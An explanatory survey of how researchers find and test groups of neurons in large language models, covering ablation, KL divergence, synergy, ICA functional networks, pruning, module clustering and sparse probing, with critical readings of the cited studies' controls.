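# How groups of neurons work together in large language models, and how to find them repeatably

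## What a neuron group is, and what local and distributed computation mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Most current models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers of the same kind. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers in this field often use, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or about 459,000 neurons. A neuron group is any set of these neurons that someone claims work together. Researchers also call these groups modules, communities, coalitions or functional networks.

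The study of such groups is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Claims in this field can be hard to compare, partly because "work together" and "distributed" each have more than one meaning.

### One token's path through a layer

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", and the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to "essential" as the next word. To compute this probability, the model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. The vector for "an" is the starting value of that position's residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

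*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer adds to the residual stream twice. First, attention components called heads read the residual streams of the current and earlier positions, give each position a weight, and add a weighted mixture to the current stream. This is how the position of "an" gets information about "services" or "play". The feed-forward block, or MLP, then reads the stream at that one position and adds another vector to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

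Because each layer only adds to a running sum, layer 2's contribution is still part of the sum at layer 14 unless a later component adds its opposite. Neurons many layers apart can therefore contribute to the same result without being directly connected.

The neurons are inside the MLP. In the simplest design each has an input weight vector, a nonlinear function and an output weight vector. The model takes the dot product of the (rescaled) residual stream with the input weights, which measures how far the stream points in that direction, and passes the result through the nonlinearity. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The model multiplies the output weights by it and adds the product to the stream:

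MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ

where nⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼ its output weight vector. When researchers say that a neuron "reads" one direction and "writes" another, they mean these two steps and nothing more.

Most recent models complicate the picture with a gate. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write its activation as

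n = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the rescaled stream and Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs and roughly returns its input for large positive ones. Such an activation can be strongly negative. The same neuron can then add its output direction in one context and subtract it in another, so a study that counts only positive activations as "active" will miss part of what the neuron does.

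### Why the numbers after the nonlinearity are special

A layer's activity can be written in infinitely many coordinate systems, but a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately gives a reason to single out neurons. Ferrando and colleagues show this using a rotation. In a network with two matrices and no nonlinearity, the output is xW₁W₂. If we rotate the middle vector by any rotation matrix O and let the next matrix undo it, the output xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ is the same. The individual numbers in the middle vector therefore have no meaning on their own, since they can all change without affecting the network's behaviour. If a nonlinearity acts on each of those numbers separately, rotating before it and rotating back after it changes the output, so we can no longer rotate the coordinates freely.

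Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for them. The coordinates of the residual stream do not qualify, and neither do those of the MLP's output, which the model computes by mixing all the activations after the nonlinearity.

The choice between activations and MLP output coordinates matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama-3.1-8B that would preserve subject-verb agreement ("The parents" followed by "are", "The parent" by "is"). They needed about a hundred times fewer activations than output coordinates, and they hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Some earlier reports that neurons are a poor unit of analysis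 used the output coordinates as their baseline.

A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a single neuron does. It does not guarantee a tidy answer.

### Removing neurons and measuring the damage

Researchers test whether a neuron matters for a prediction by replacing its activation and letting the rest of the model recompute. This is called ablation, and it has three common forms.

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. As *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) writes it out, this deletes the neuron's term from the MLP sum and leaves the layer's other neurons as they were.
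- **Mean ablation** puts in the neuron's average activation over some dataset.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the activation that the neuron had on another input.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling test different things. If a neuron's activation is near 3 on all text, zero ablation removes a constant that later layers may depend on, and the damage can look like evidence that the neuron has a specific role. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation. Resampling can be narrower still. Swapping in activations from "The parent" while the model processes "The parents" tests little besides grammatical number. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into states it never reaches on real text. They also describe self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one, so that ablation understates what the missing component normally contributes.

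The damage needs a scale. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token distribution p of the intact model and the distribution q after ablation:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)], summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose only two words are possible and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If ablation shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms), although the most likely word does not change. If ablation swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76. Arora and colleagues use a narrower measure, the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb form, which by design excludes every other word.

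A group is necessary for a prediction if ablating it changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays much the same when a wider set of components is ablated and only the group is kept from that set. Any claim of sufficiency should therefore state what the wider set is. Shilov and colleagues ablate the other MLP neurons in the layers they are testing, except for a few "always on" neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts, and leave attention and all other layers running. They count a KL divergence of at least 0.7 as showing necessity and one of at most 0.2 as showing sufficiency, though other cut-offs would be defensible. A fair test also includes a control, a random set of neurons with the same size and layer distribution, because removing enough neurons of any kind does harm.

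### Three things "work together" can mean

The neurons in a group may be active at the same time, they may write to the same direction in the residual stream, or removing them together may change the output in a way that removing each one separately would not predict. None of these properties implies the others, though people often conflate them. Two neurons can respond to the same sentences even if later layers don't use one of them. Two others might both promote words that begin with a vowel but never be active together, because one responds in medical text and the other in legal text. Two gated neurons with identical output weights can even push in opposite directions, because one activation may be positive while the other is negative.

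A small example shows how all three differ. Let A and B be neurons that are either on (1) or off (0), with all four combinations equally common, and let the concept be present when exactly one of them is on (exclusive-or). Suppose the next layer computes the concept by taking the absolute difference of A and B.

| A | B | Concept | Model's answer with A set to zero | Model's answer with both set to zero |
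|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | absent | absent |
| 1 | 0 | present | absent | absent |
| 0 | 1 | present | present | absent |
| 1 | 1 | absent | present | absent |

A alone gives no information about the concept, which is present half the time whether A is on or off. The same is true of B. Together, A and B fully determine whether the concept is present, but a linear probe cannot compute this from them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations, and a linear one outputs "present" whenever aA + bB + c is above zero, for some fixed a, b and c. The two "present" rows require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The two "absent" rows require c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four rows right.

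Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable minus the uncertainty that remains after observing another (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014, *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*). Here A and B each supply 0 bits about the concept alone, but together they supply the full 1 bit. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses the term "synergistic" for information that is available only from sources taken jointly. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021) illustrates it with exclusive-or.

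Recording which neurons are active together would miss the pair, because A and B are statistically independent and the concept is absent when both are active. Their output directions can also be at right angles. Only their joint effect connects them, and even that is easy to misread. Removing A makes the second and fourth rows wrong in opposite directions, so averaging the signed change over all inputs makes A appear to have no effect. In the fourth row, removing A alone gives a wrong answer but removing both neurons gives the right one, so the effect of a group is not always the sum of its members' effects.

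An exclusive-or can have a natural interpretation, though this doesn't mean that language models compute many of them. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) imagines a later neuron that should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. A linear function can pick out the right cases if there is one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, but not if there are separate neurons for colour and for shape.

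### Localised, distributed, redundant

A computation is localised if a few neurons carry most of its causal effect and distributed if the effect spreads over many. To make this measurable, rank the neurons by estimated importance (often with attribution, a cheap estimate based on gradients), keep the top k intact, ablate the rest, and compute

share(k) = [score with top k kept − score with none kept] / [score with all kept − score with none kept]

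Arora and colleagues call this quantity faithfulness. If the share gets close to 1 at small k, the computation is localised. For subject-verb agreement, it got close to 1 at roughly 200 neurons, well under 0.1% of the model's total. No agreed value of k separates localised from distributed computation, and the curve depends on the ranking, the score and the form of ablation. A poor ranking will make a localised computation look distributed. Reporting k and the share together is more informative than calling a computation localised or distributed.

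Redundancy differs from distributed computation, though the two can look alike in single-neuron tests. If two neurons can each do a job alone, removing either changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In a distributed computation, each removal impairs the computation a little and the effects add up, whereas with redundancy there is almost no effect until the last capable neuron is removed. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons that favour vowel-initial words after "an". With the other MLP neurons in the same layers already ablated, removing any one of the six left the average KL divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56.

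Those six neurons sit in six different layers, between layer 2 and layer 14. The measure above depends on how many neurons take part, not how many layers they occupy, so the computation counts as localised even though it is spread over much of the model's depth.

### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as legal citations and the names of fish. These things may have something in common that the observer has missed.

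One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons and is nearly at right angles to the others. Because the directions aren't exactly at right angles, an active feature makes others appear slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are rare and seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, it began to store more of them, in directions that were no longer all at right angles.

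Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, because a network with fewer features than neurons could also produce them if its features were not aligned with the neuron axes. If a feature is a direction, a list of member neurons omits how much each one contributes, and one neuron may belong to many groups. To try to recover such directions, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express activations in a larger set of learned features.

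Olah points out that "distributed representation" covers both superposition and composition, where separate neurons for "green" and "square" jointly represent a green square. Both describe how a network stores information, whereas the previous section used "distributed" in a causal sense, to describe how many neurons a prediction depends on.

### What it means to find a group again

A neuron group found in one analysis may appear only because of the text sample or a software setting. Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis at three levels, but success at one level is little evidence of success at the others.

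The researcher reruns the procedure on the same model with the same analysis choices, but with a fresh sample of text from the same source or with a different seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). A group that changes between runs is at least partly noise.

A repeat can use the **same model with other defensible choices**, such as mean ablation instead of zero ablation, or a different collection of text. Shilov and colleagues report that their groups are sensitive to the data used in the search and to a setting that controls how finely the search divides the neurons.

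**Separately trained models.** Here the seed controls the training of the model itself, including its random starting weights. Neuron numbers can't be used to compare these models. Although the nonlinearity rules out rotations, shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's behavior. Neuron 11,888 in layer 14 of one model therefore doesn't correspond to the neuron with the same number in another, and researchers have to match neurons by what activates them or how they affect the output.

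## Groups found by recording which neurons are active together

A simple way to look for neuron groups is to run a model on many texts and record which neurons' activations rise and fall together. Neuroscientists do something similar with brain scans, and several recent studies borrow their methods directly. The approach needs no labels and no prior guess about what the model is computing. But recording doesn't change the model, so it can't by itself show that a group affects the output. Showing that requires an intervention, which not every study includes.

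### Correlation, and the neurons that are always active

The recordings form a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. An input may be one token position, or a whole text if the researcher averages over its tokens. The usual measure of whether two columns move together is the Pearson correlation:

r = mean of [(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)] / (sₓ s_y)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two neurons' average activations, and sₓ and s_y are their standard deviations. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. A clustering algorithm can then put strongly correlated neurons in the same group. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, so researchers often compress the data first or analyze one layer at a time.

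Subtracting the averages is important. Suppose a researcher skips this step and counts how often two neurons are active on the same input, using 10,000 inputs. Neurons A and B are each active on 9,000 inputs, independently of each other, so both are active on about 8,100. Neurons C and D are each active on only 100 inputs, but both are active on 80, when about 1 would be expected by chance. The raw count ranks A and B far above C and D. Because A and B are active on nearly everything, the researcher would find the same "group" on any task, whether the inputs were news, code or arithmetic.

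Shilov and colleagues ran into this problem when they counted how often pairs of neurons were both important to a prediction. They replaced each raw count with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected from how often each neuron is important separately. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons from their groups.

Correlation corrects for a constant level of activity but not for a common influence. If 500 neurons all respond more strongly near the start of a text, they will correlate with one another on any dataset that includes the starts of texts.

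### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) can put a neuron in more than one group, while most clustering methods put each neuron in exactly one. Neuroscientists use ICA to find brain networks in functional MRI scans, which track blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They assume that each voxel's signal is a weighted sum of the activity of several networks, and ICA recovers the networks from these sums. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply ICA to a language model by treating its units as voxels and its successive token positions as moments in time.

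The model is X = AS. X holds the recorded signals, S holds a smaller number of hidden source signals, and the mixing matrix A gives the weight of each source in each recorded signal. Take three neurons and two sources:

neuron 1 = 2.0 s₁
neuron 2 = 1.5 s₁ + 1.2 s₂
neuron 3 = 1.8 s₂

The weights for s₁ are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and those for s₂ are 0, 1.2 and 1.8. To turn weights into groups, the researcher picks a threshold and keeps the neurons whose weights exceed it, so membership depends partly on that choice. A threshold of 1 gives the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, with neuron 2 in both, while a threshold of 1.4 gives {1, 2} and {3}.

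ICA looks for sources that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If s₁ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and s₂ is its square, their correlation is zero, yet s₁ determines s₂.

Liu, Gao and colleagues use an algorithm called FastICA. It first centres the signals and "whitens" them, which means transforming them into uncorrelated signals with equal variance. Any rotation of whitened signals is also white, so whitening alone doesn't identify the sources. FastICA then searches for the rotation whose directions make the data look least like a normal distribution. A sum of independent signals tends to look more normal than the individual signals, so the least normal directions are the best candidates for unmixed sources. The algorithm adjusts one direction per component,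 keeps the directions at right angles, and stops when they no longer change.

Six months later, some of the same researchers used a variant called CanICA to decide which neurons to remove from a model (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*). They read the groups from S instead of A because their data matrix was transposed relative to the earlier one.

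| | Rows of X | Columns of X | What ICA assumes to be independent | Where each neuron's weights are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Gao and colleagues | neurons | token positions | the sources' activity over the text | mixing matrix A |
| Liu, Ning and colleagues | token positions | neurons | the networks' weights across neurons | source matrix S |

In each case, the group comes from whichever matrix has an entry for every neuron. The assumptions differ, and neither is obviously right for language. Independence over the text is doubtful because topics exclude one another. For example, a passage of Python is unlikely to also be a French news report. Independence across neurons implies that a neuron with a large weight in one network is no more likely than any other to have a large weight in another network, which would be false if some neurons have large weights in many networks.

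### Functional networks in GPT-2, Qwen and ChatGLM

Liu, Gao and colleagues studied GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B-base. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of an MLP's output vector, not an activation after the nonlinearity. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these coordinates and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688. Each coordinate mixes the activations of all the neurons in its layer, so the study is only indirect evidence about groups of neurons.

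The researchers first tested whether the networks recur. They pooled 100 texts from each of four datasets (news, Wikipedia, maths problems and code) and extracted ten template networks. They then decomposed 100 further texts one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a template. A network counted if its intersection over union with a template was at least 0.2, meaning that the members they shared made up at least a fifth of all the distinct members across the two. For example, two groups of 30 must share at least 10 members.

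In GPT-2, 39 of the 40 combinations of template and dataset produced matches, with up to 208 per combination. In Qwen2.5-3B, 23 of the 40 combinations produced none. ChatGLM3-6B had 19 matches in total. Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions too finely for ten components to capture, which is possible, but they did not test it.

One Qwen template matched between 55 and 73 networks on every kind of text. It may be a network that the model uses for everything, or it may be a few coordinates that vary a lot on any input, which would be the always-active problem in another form. ICA conventionally gives each source a variance of 1, so a unit's squared weights, summed over a full set of components, equal the unit's variance. Units that vary a lot must therefore have large weights in some components, and a single threshold for all units selects them more readily.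 Dividing each unit by its standard deviation beforehand would remove this bias. The pruning study does this, but the procedure in the February paper includes only centring and whitening, and its formula for A reverses the whitening.

The same paper tests for causal effects by fine-tuning GPT-2 on several tasks and then masking the coordinates in its networks. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, the intact model's accuracy was 0.861. Masking one network of 36 coordinates cut this to 0.575, and masking another of 15 cut it to 0.675. But masking any one of six others, out of ten networks in total, barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 0.839 and 0.854. These six included the largest network, which has 72 coordinates.

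The next comparison was between masking all ten networks together, less than 2% of the coordinates, and masking a random 15%.

| Task for GPT-2 | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
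| SQuAD (answering questions, F1 score) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

The random mask removes over seven times as many coordinates and does far less harm, so ICA clearly picked out coordinates that GPT-2 depends on. It is less clear whether ICA picked out *groups*. Most members of the networks sit in the deeper layers, and the random mask doesn't match that distribution or how much the coordinates vary. Removing high-variance coordinates from the same layers, chosen without regard to which ones are active together, might do as much damage.

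Masking ten networks severely damaged both larger models. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0 on SST-2 and from 0.719 to 0 on AG News. Guessing between two sentiments should give about half the right answers, so a score of 0 suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. After losing single networks, ChatGLM3-6B also produced some unusable summaries of a news article, with strings of repeated numbers or fragments in mixed languages, while masking a random 15% left a fluent summary. That summary is the only random control for either of the larger models, and it is a single unscored example. The damage looks like a general breakdown, so it gives little reason to assign a particular function to a particular network.

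The researchers also ran the reverse test. They decomposed the signals into 10, 64, 128, 256 or 512 components, kept every coordinate in any of the resulting networks, and masked the rest. GPT-2's accuracy on AG News was 0.685 with 86 coordinates left, 0.846 with 830, and 0.861 with 1,606, which matched the intact model. Liu, Gao and colleagues conclude that about 10% of neurons are enough for acceptable performance, but the share varies by task. On QNLI, the smallest set that came close to full performance had 2,111 coordinates, or 23%.

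Some of the other rows are hard to interpret. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 0.6913 at every setting from 64 components up, very likely because each model was giving the same answer to every sentence. The keeping experiment also has no random control, so we can't tell from it how well a model would do with 1,606 randomly chosen coordinates.

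### Pruning as a test of usefulness

If functional networks are real working units, removing neurons from a model should harm it less when those networks are kept intact than when the neurons are chosen by some other rule. Liu, Ning and colleagues tested this by pruning, which means permanently removing parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. They recorded the outputs of the two reading steps in each gated MLP, so their units do correspond to individual neurons, and standardised each output to a z-score.

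The researchers ran CanICA on one layer at a time, because ICA on millions of units at once is slow and may not converge. As a result, they could not find networks that span layers. Each run used 40 passages from WikiText-2 and extracted 128 networks. The researchers thresholded the source matrix to get the members of each network, and kept a neuron if it belonged to any network in any run.

The comparison covered four existing methods, none of which was retrained after pruning. LLM-Pruner removes sets of weights that depend on each other structurally, SliceGPT deletes rows and columns using principal component analysis, and Shortened LLaMA removes entire transformer blocks. FLAP scores each channel by how much it fluctuates and adds a bias term to compensate for what it removes. Liu, Ning and colleagues tested their own method with and without the same compensation. The table gives perplexity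 on WikiText-2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 12 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, 20% pruned | Vicuna-7B, 30% pruned | LLaMA2-7B, 20% pruned | LLaMA2-7B, 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Functional networks, compensated | 15.8 | 24.1 | 16.7 | 25.5 |
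| FLAP, compensated | 16.3 | 21.5 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| Functional networks, uncompensated | 16.4 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 29.0 |
| FLAP, uncompensated | 16.7 | 24.8 | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| LLM-Pruner | 27.3 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 51.3 |
| Shortened LLaMA | 25.9 | 244.9 | 28.9 | 691.5 |
| SliceGPT | 60.9 | 177.2 | 72.2 | 240.0 |

Functional networks easily beat three of the four methods on this measure. The relevant comparison for neuron groups is with FLAP, because FLAP ranks channels one by one and ignores which are active together. With compensation, functional networks have slightly lower perplexity than FLAP at 20% pruning and clearly higher perplexity at 30%. Accuracy, averaged over the study's six multiple-choice benchmarks, follows the same pattern. At 20% pruning, functional networks score 0.543 to FLAP's 0.533 on Vicuna and 0.537 to 0.536 on LLaMA2. At 30%, they score 0.490 to FLAP's 0.504 on Vicuna and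 0.494 to 0.508 on LLaMA2. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, which its results at 20% pruning partly support but its results at 30% do not.

Even a clear win would have been weak evidence for groups, because the method merges them. Splitting 3,200 passages into batches of 40 gives 80 runs, which produce 10,240 networks in a layer with 11,008 neurons. Merging these networks in effect selects any neuron that had a large weight in at least one of them, and discards the information about which neurons were grouped together. The number of components also had an erratic effect. In a smaller trial on Vicuna, perplexity was 22.3 with 10 components, 23.2 with 64, 18.5 with 256 and 20.2 with 512. We might expect a steadier trend if the networks were natural units of the model, although Liu, Ning and colleagues suspect that the 512-component run failed to converge.

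### Dividing all the neurons at once

Layer-by-layer ICA cannot find groups that span layers, and neither ICA study determines which inputs a group is for. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, address both limits by sorting neurons and inputs at the same time. For every neuron and input, they average the absolute activation over the input's tokens, then convert each neuron's averages to z-scores. A neuron that is equally active on every input therefore scores about zero on all of them, which deals with the problem of always-active neurons. But because activations are averaged over each input, two neurons count as active together if they respond to the same document, even if they never respond to the same token.

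The method divides the model's neurons and the inputs into K modules, and every neuron and every input must go into exactly one. Module k has a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of inputs Sₖ. The aim is to maximise

L = ξ × B

where ξ is the average z-score over all pairs of a neuron and an input in the same module, and

B = K / Σₖ [1 / (|Uₖ| |Sₖ|)]

is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, counting a module's size as its neurons times its inputs. Without B, the best score could go to one enormous module and several tiny ones. The harmonic mean punishes this severely. Two modules of size 100 give B = 100, while modules of size 199 and 1 give B of about 2.

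Trying every possible division is out of the question, so Yu and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, IterD:

1. Start from a rough division, for example one made by k-means clustering.
2. Hold the inputs fixed, go through the neurons one at a time, and move each to the module that gives the highest L.
3. Hold the neurons fixed and do the same for the inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

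Each move takes effect before the algorithm checks the next neuron or input, so the result can depend on the starting division and the order in which it checks them. There may also be a better division that no single move can reach.

Yu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 8,400 instructions split equally among seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics. They compared IterD with k-means, mini-batch k-means, agglomerative clustering, spectral clustering and spectral co-clustering. IterD got the highest L at every setting. For the 7B model with ten modules, it reached 25.2 million, against 16.9 million for the best baseline. This is unsurprising, since none of the baselines is designed to maximise L. Their heatmap shows each module's neurons most active on that module's own inputs, which is also expected because the algorithm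 arranges the data to produce that pattern.

A fairer test represents each input by its average activation in each of the K modules and trains a linear classifier to predict the input's category from those K numbers. On 1,400 held-out inputs, logistic regression on the 7B model's modules was right 60.0% of the time with five modules, 75.4% with ten and 82.4% with fifteen. The best baselines got 52.5%, 73.4% and 79.1%, and guessing would get about 14%. So the modules carry information about the type of task, somewhat more than ordinary clusters do, although the lead at ten modules is only 28 inputs. The baselines don't include a random division of the neurons, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from averaging large numbers of neurons of any kind. Yu and colleagues also discarded every instruction that fitted more than one category, which favours tidy modules.

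Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving a language model the inputs that activated each one most strongly and asking what those inputs had in common. With ten modules in the 3B model, the algorithmic programming module had the most neurons in layer 23, and the module for simple information requests had the most in layers 1 and 2. With twenty modules, programming split into debugging and software engineering, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. They interpret this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model. It may equally reflect a hierarchy in the instructions, because the algorithm clusters neurons and instructions together, and asking for more clusters usually produces finer ones.

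When the neurons were grouped into five modules, one was labelled "Short, Direct Queries". A module like this could reflect just the length of the prompt. A neuron that responds at the start of any text would have a high average activation on short inputs, because the start makes up a larger share of them.

### Active together without working together

Prompt length is one shared cause that can make two neurons active together. They may also read the same direction in the residual stream or receive input from the same attention head. The recordings look the same whether the neurons then work together or use the shared input for unrelated things. A group's output can also be cancelled or go unused. This may be true of the six GPT-2 networks whose masking hardly changed accuracy on AG News, at least for that task.

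Only an intervention can distinguish these possibilities, and the three studies differ in how much they intervened. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, so their modules are identified only by which neurons are active together. Liu, Gao and colleagues removed networks one at a time and together, but scored a random control only for GPT-2. The pruning study is also an intervention, but it tests the merged set of surviving neurons rather than individual networks.

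*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows why the extra step is needed, though it studies attention heads, not neurons. Xu adapted a clustering method that others had used on sparse-autoencoder features, and counted a head as "on" whenever its attention was more focused than its own median. Every head is therefore on for half the inputs, so none can join a group just by being on more often. Xu ablated each candidate group and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

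In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the groups passed. Ablating one group of five heads in OLMo raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random sets, although this was on an artificial task that the intact model got right only 1% of the time. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of the 64 MLP blocks in a layer, Xu clustered the heads separately for inputs that took similar routes. These clusters matched known types of head better than clusters from random splits of the inputs did, by 3.05 standard deviations, but ablating the group tested made the model's predictions slightly better.

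*FNF* (2026) uses ICA networks as fingerprints for deciding whether two models belong to the same family, which requires only consistent activity. Explaining a prediction also requires knowing whether the neurons affect the output. Shilov and colleagues found that groups chosen by ranking neurons by activation alone passed causal tests on a much smaller share of prompts than groups chosen by estimated effect on the output.

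## Groups found by training classifiers on neuron activity

Groups found by recording come without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each group is for. In probing, the researcher first picks a property, such as whether a text is in French, and then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the neurons' activations. If a few neurons are enough for a good prediction, they are a candidate group for that property. Probing also has roots in neuroscience. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts that researchers there used linear decoders to study how biological neurons represent information.

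### The linear probe

The researcher labels a set of inputs for some property, runs the model on them, and records a vector h of activations for each one, usually from a single layer. A linear probe then computes a score, w·h + b, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. In logistic regression, the most common version, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability that the input has the property. For example, if two neurons have weights of 2 and −1 and activations of 1.5 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model. The probe's accuracy on inputs held out of training measures how well a linear rule can recover the property.

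What the probe detects depends heavily on the negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of probing for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will classify well. If they are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to all political content will classify well. Averaging activations over a whole text causes a similar ambiguity, because a neuron for French nouns then looks much like a neuron for French.

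### Limiting the probe to k neurons

A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 weights, and ordinary training leaves most of them non-zero, so the probe doesn't pick out a group. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons. Choosing those neurons is difficult because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three, too many to try one by one.

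The quickest method scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on positive and on negative examples, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Another method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats this on the remaining neurons until k are left. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an optimisation algorithm that can find a provably optimal set for the training data. With every method, they then trained a new logistic regression on only the chosen neurons.

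Both adaptive thresholding and the exact algorithm began by discarding neurons with small average differences, which can exclude useful members of a group. Suppose neuron A's activation is the signal plus an unrelated quantity, and neuron B's activation is just that unrelated quantity. B alone gives no information about the label, so a method that scores neurons one at a time will drop it, even though A − B recovers the signal.

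Plotting held-out performance against k shows how concentrated the information is. If one neuron does nearly as well as 256, that neuron contains almost everything a linear probe can extract. If performance keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread across many neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false factual statements, sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe was detecting a reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

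The curve can mislead in two ways. It shows the smallest group that is enough, so a hundred identical copies of one neuron would give the same curve as a single neuron. It also doesn't distinguish superposition from composition. A "living female footballer" probe could need three neurons because one responds to living people, one to women and one to football. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) adds that a strong classifier can make a poor ranking of neurons look good, and recommends testing each ranking with a classifier that wasn't used to produce it.

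### What sparse probes found in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. These included human languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. They judged the probes mainly by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags).

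For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", the researchers looked in early layers for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word alone. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a wider sample of text they also responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases. The researchers then summed the activations of three neurons from one layer. Each of the three responds to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. A plausible reason is that the other things differ from neuron to neuron, so little else activates all three. The three neurons are useful as a group because their sum identifies the phrase much more reliably than any one of them does.

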